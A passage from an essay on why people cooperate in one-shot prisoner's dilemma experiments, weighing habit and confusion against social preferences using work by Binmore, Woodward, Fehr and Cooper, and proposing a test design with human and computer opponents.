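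Woodward's example of tipping raises a similar difficulty outside the laboratory. Many people tip in restaurants they will never return to. They do this repeatedly, with a different waiter each time, so they have had plenty of practice at something close to a single play. If people lose cooperative habits through such practice, it isn't clear why they keep this one. The desire to avoid companions' disapproval may explain some tips, but not those left by people eating alone.

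Binmore's partial answer is that a few people with unusual preferences or strong habits can lead many others to cooperate. He applies it to an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, in which workers could reward generous employers by working harder. Many workers did so, but in 16 of the 26 final rounds where they had the opportunity, they made the least effort possible. Binmore describes a model with eight employers and nine workers, in which each person has a one-in-eight chance of being a habitual reciprocator. In one equilibrium, everyone is generous until near the end because the others imitate the reciprocators. But this only works if people can affect later rounds, so it doesn't explain cooperation in carefully separated single plays such as those in Iowa, or the ten workers who reciprocated in the final round.

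The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Habit and confusion seem to account for much of the cooperation among beginners, but a minority keep cooperating after practice, sometimes only conditionally. Woodward also concludes that people are of different types, with substantial shares of both selfish players and conditional cooperators. It is uncertain how large the share of conditional cooperators is after enough practice.

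A better test would follow the same participants through many single plays, half against humans and half against computers. In each play, the researcher would ask participants what they would do if the other player cooperated and what they would do if the other player defected. If habit and confusion explained all cooperation, participants would treat humans and computers alike at first, and cooperation would disappear with both. If some participants have lasting social preferences, they would keep cooperating with humans after they stopped cooperating with computers.

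The researcher could then change the payoffs and try to predict the same people's choices, which is the kind of success Binmore asks for. This would be informative because the formulas for *w* imply that a person who weighs the other player's gains should respond in definite ways to changes in each of T, R, P and S. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 1,993 people, on how such changes affect cooperation. A researcher who added computers and repeated practice to such a design could tell a stable preference from a passing habit.

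Woodward warns that we may still learn little about everyday cooperation from single plays. If people bring habits from repeated games into the laboratory, their choices there don't show that they have social preferences. If they don't, the preferences they show there may not be the ones that matter outside it. This is a strong objection to using such experiments to explain customs like the harambee, but it matters less if we only want to know how people behave when they play just once.

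### Cooperation rates and the dominance argument

Binmore's argument is about players whose payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but an experimenter controls only the money. When someone cooperates, either the money did not measure everything that mattered to them, or they chose inconsistently. Neither possibility contradicts the argument, so a cooperation rate of 60 percent or even 100 percent need not refute it, and a rate of zero would not prove it.

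Students in Iowa cooperated in 22 percent of the later plays, but that rate alone doesn't show why. Perhaps 22 percent of the students were altruists who always cooperated, or perhaps all of them wanted to defect but made mistakes 22 percent of the time. If 22 percent had always cooperated, about nine of the 40 students would have cooperated in all of the last ten plays, but only one did. If everyone had made mistakes at the same rate, only about three would have defected in all ten, but 14 did. Cooper and colleagues could reject both simple explanations only because they had followed each student's choices.

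If people defected whenever they knew the other player's move but cooperated when they didn't, that could weaken Binmore's argument more than any rate of cooperation. Binmore would call these choices inconsistent. Dal Bó mentions something close to this pattern, which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called nonconsequential reasoning, as a possible source of cooperation. If many people chose this way even after practice, the argument would be a poor guide to what they do.
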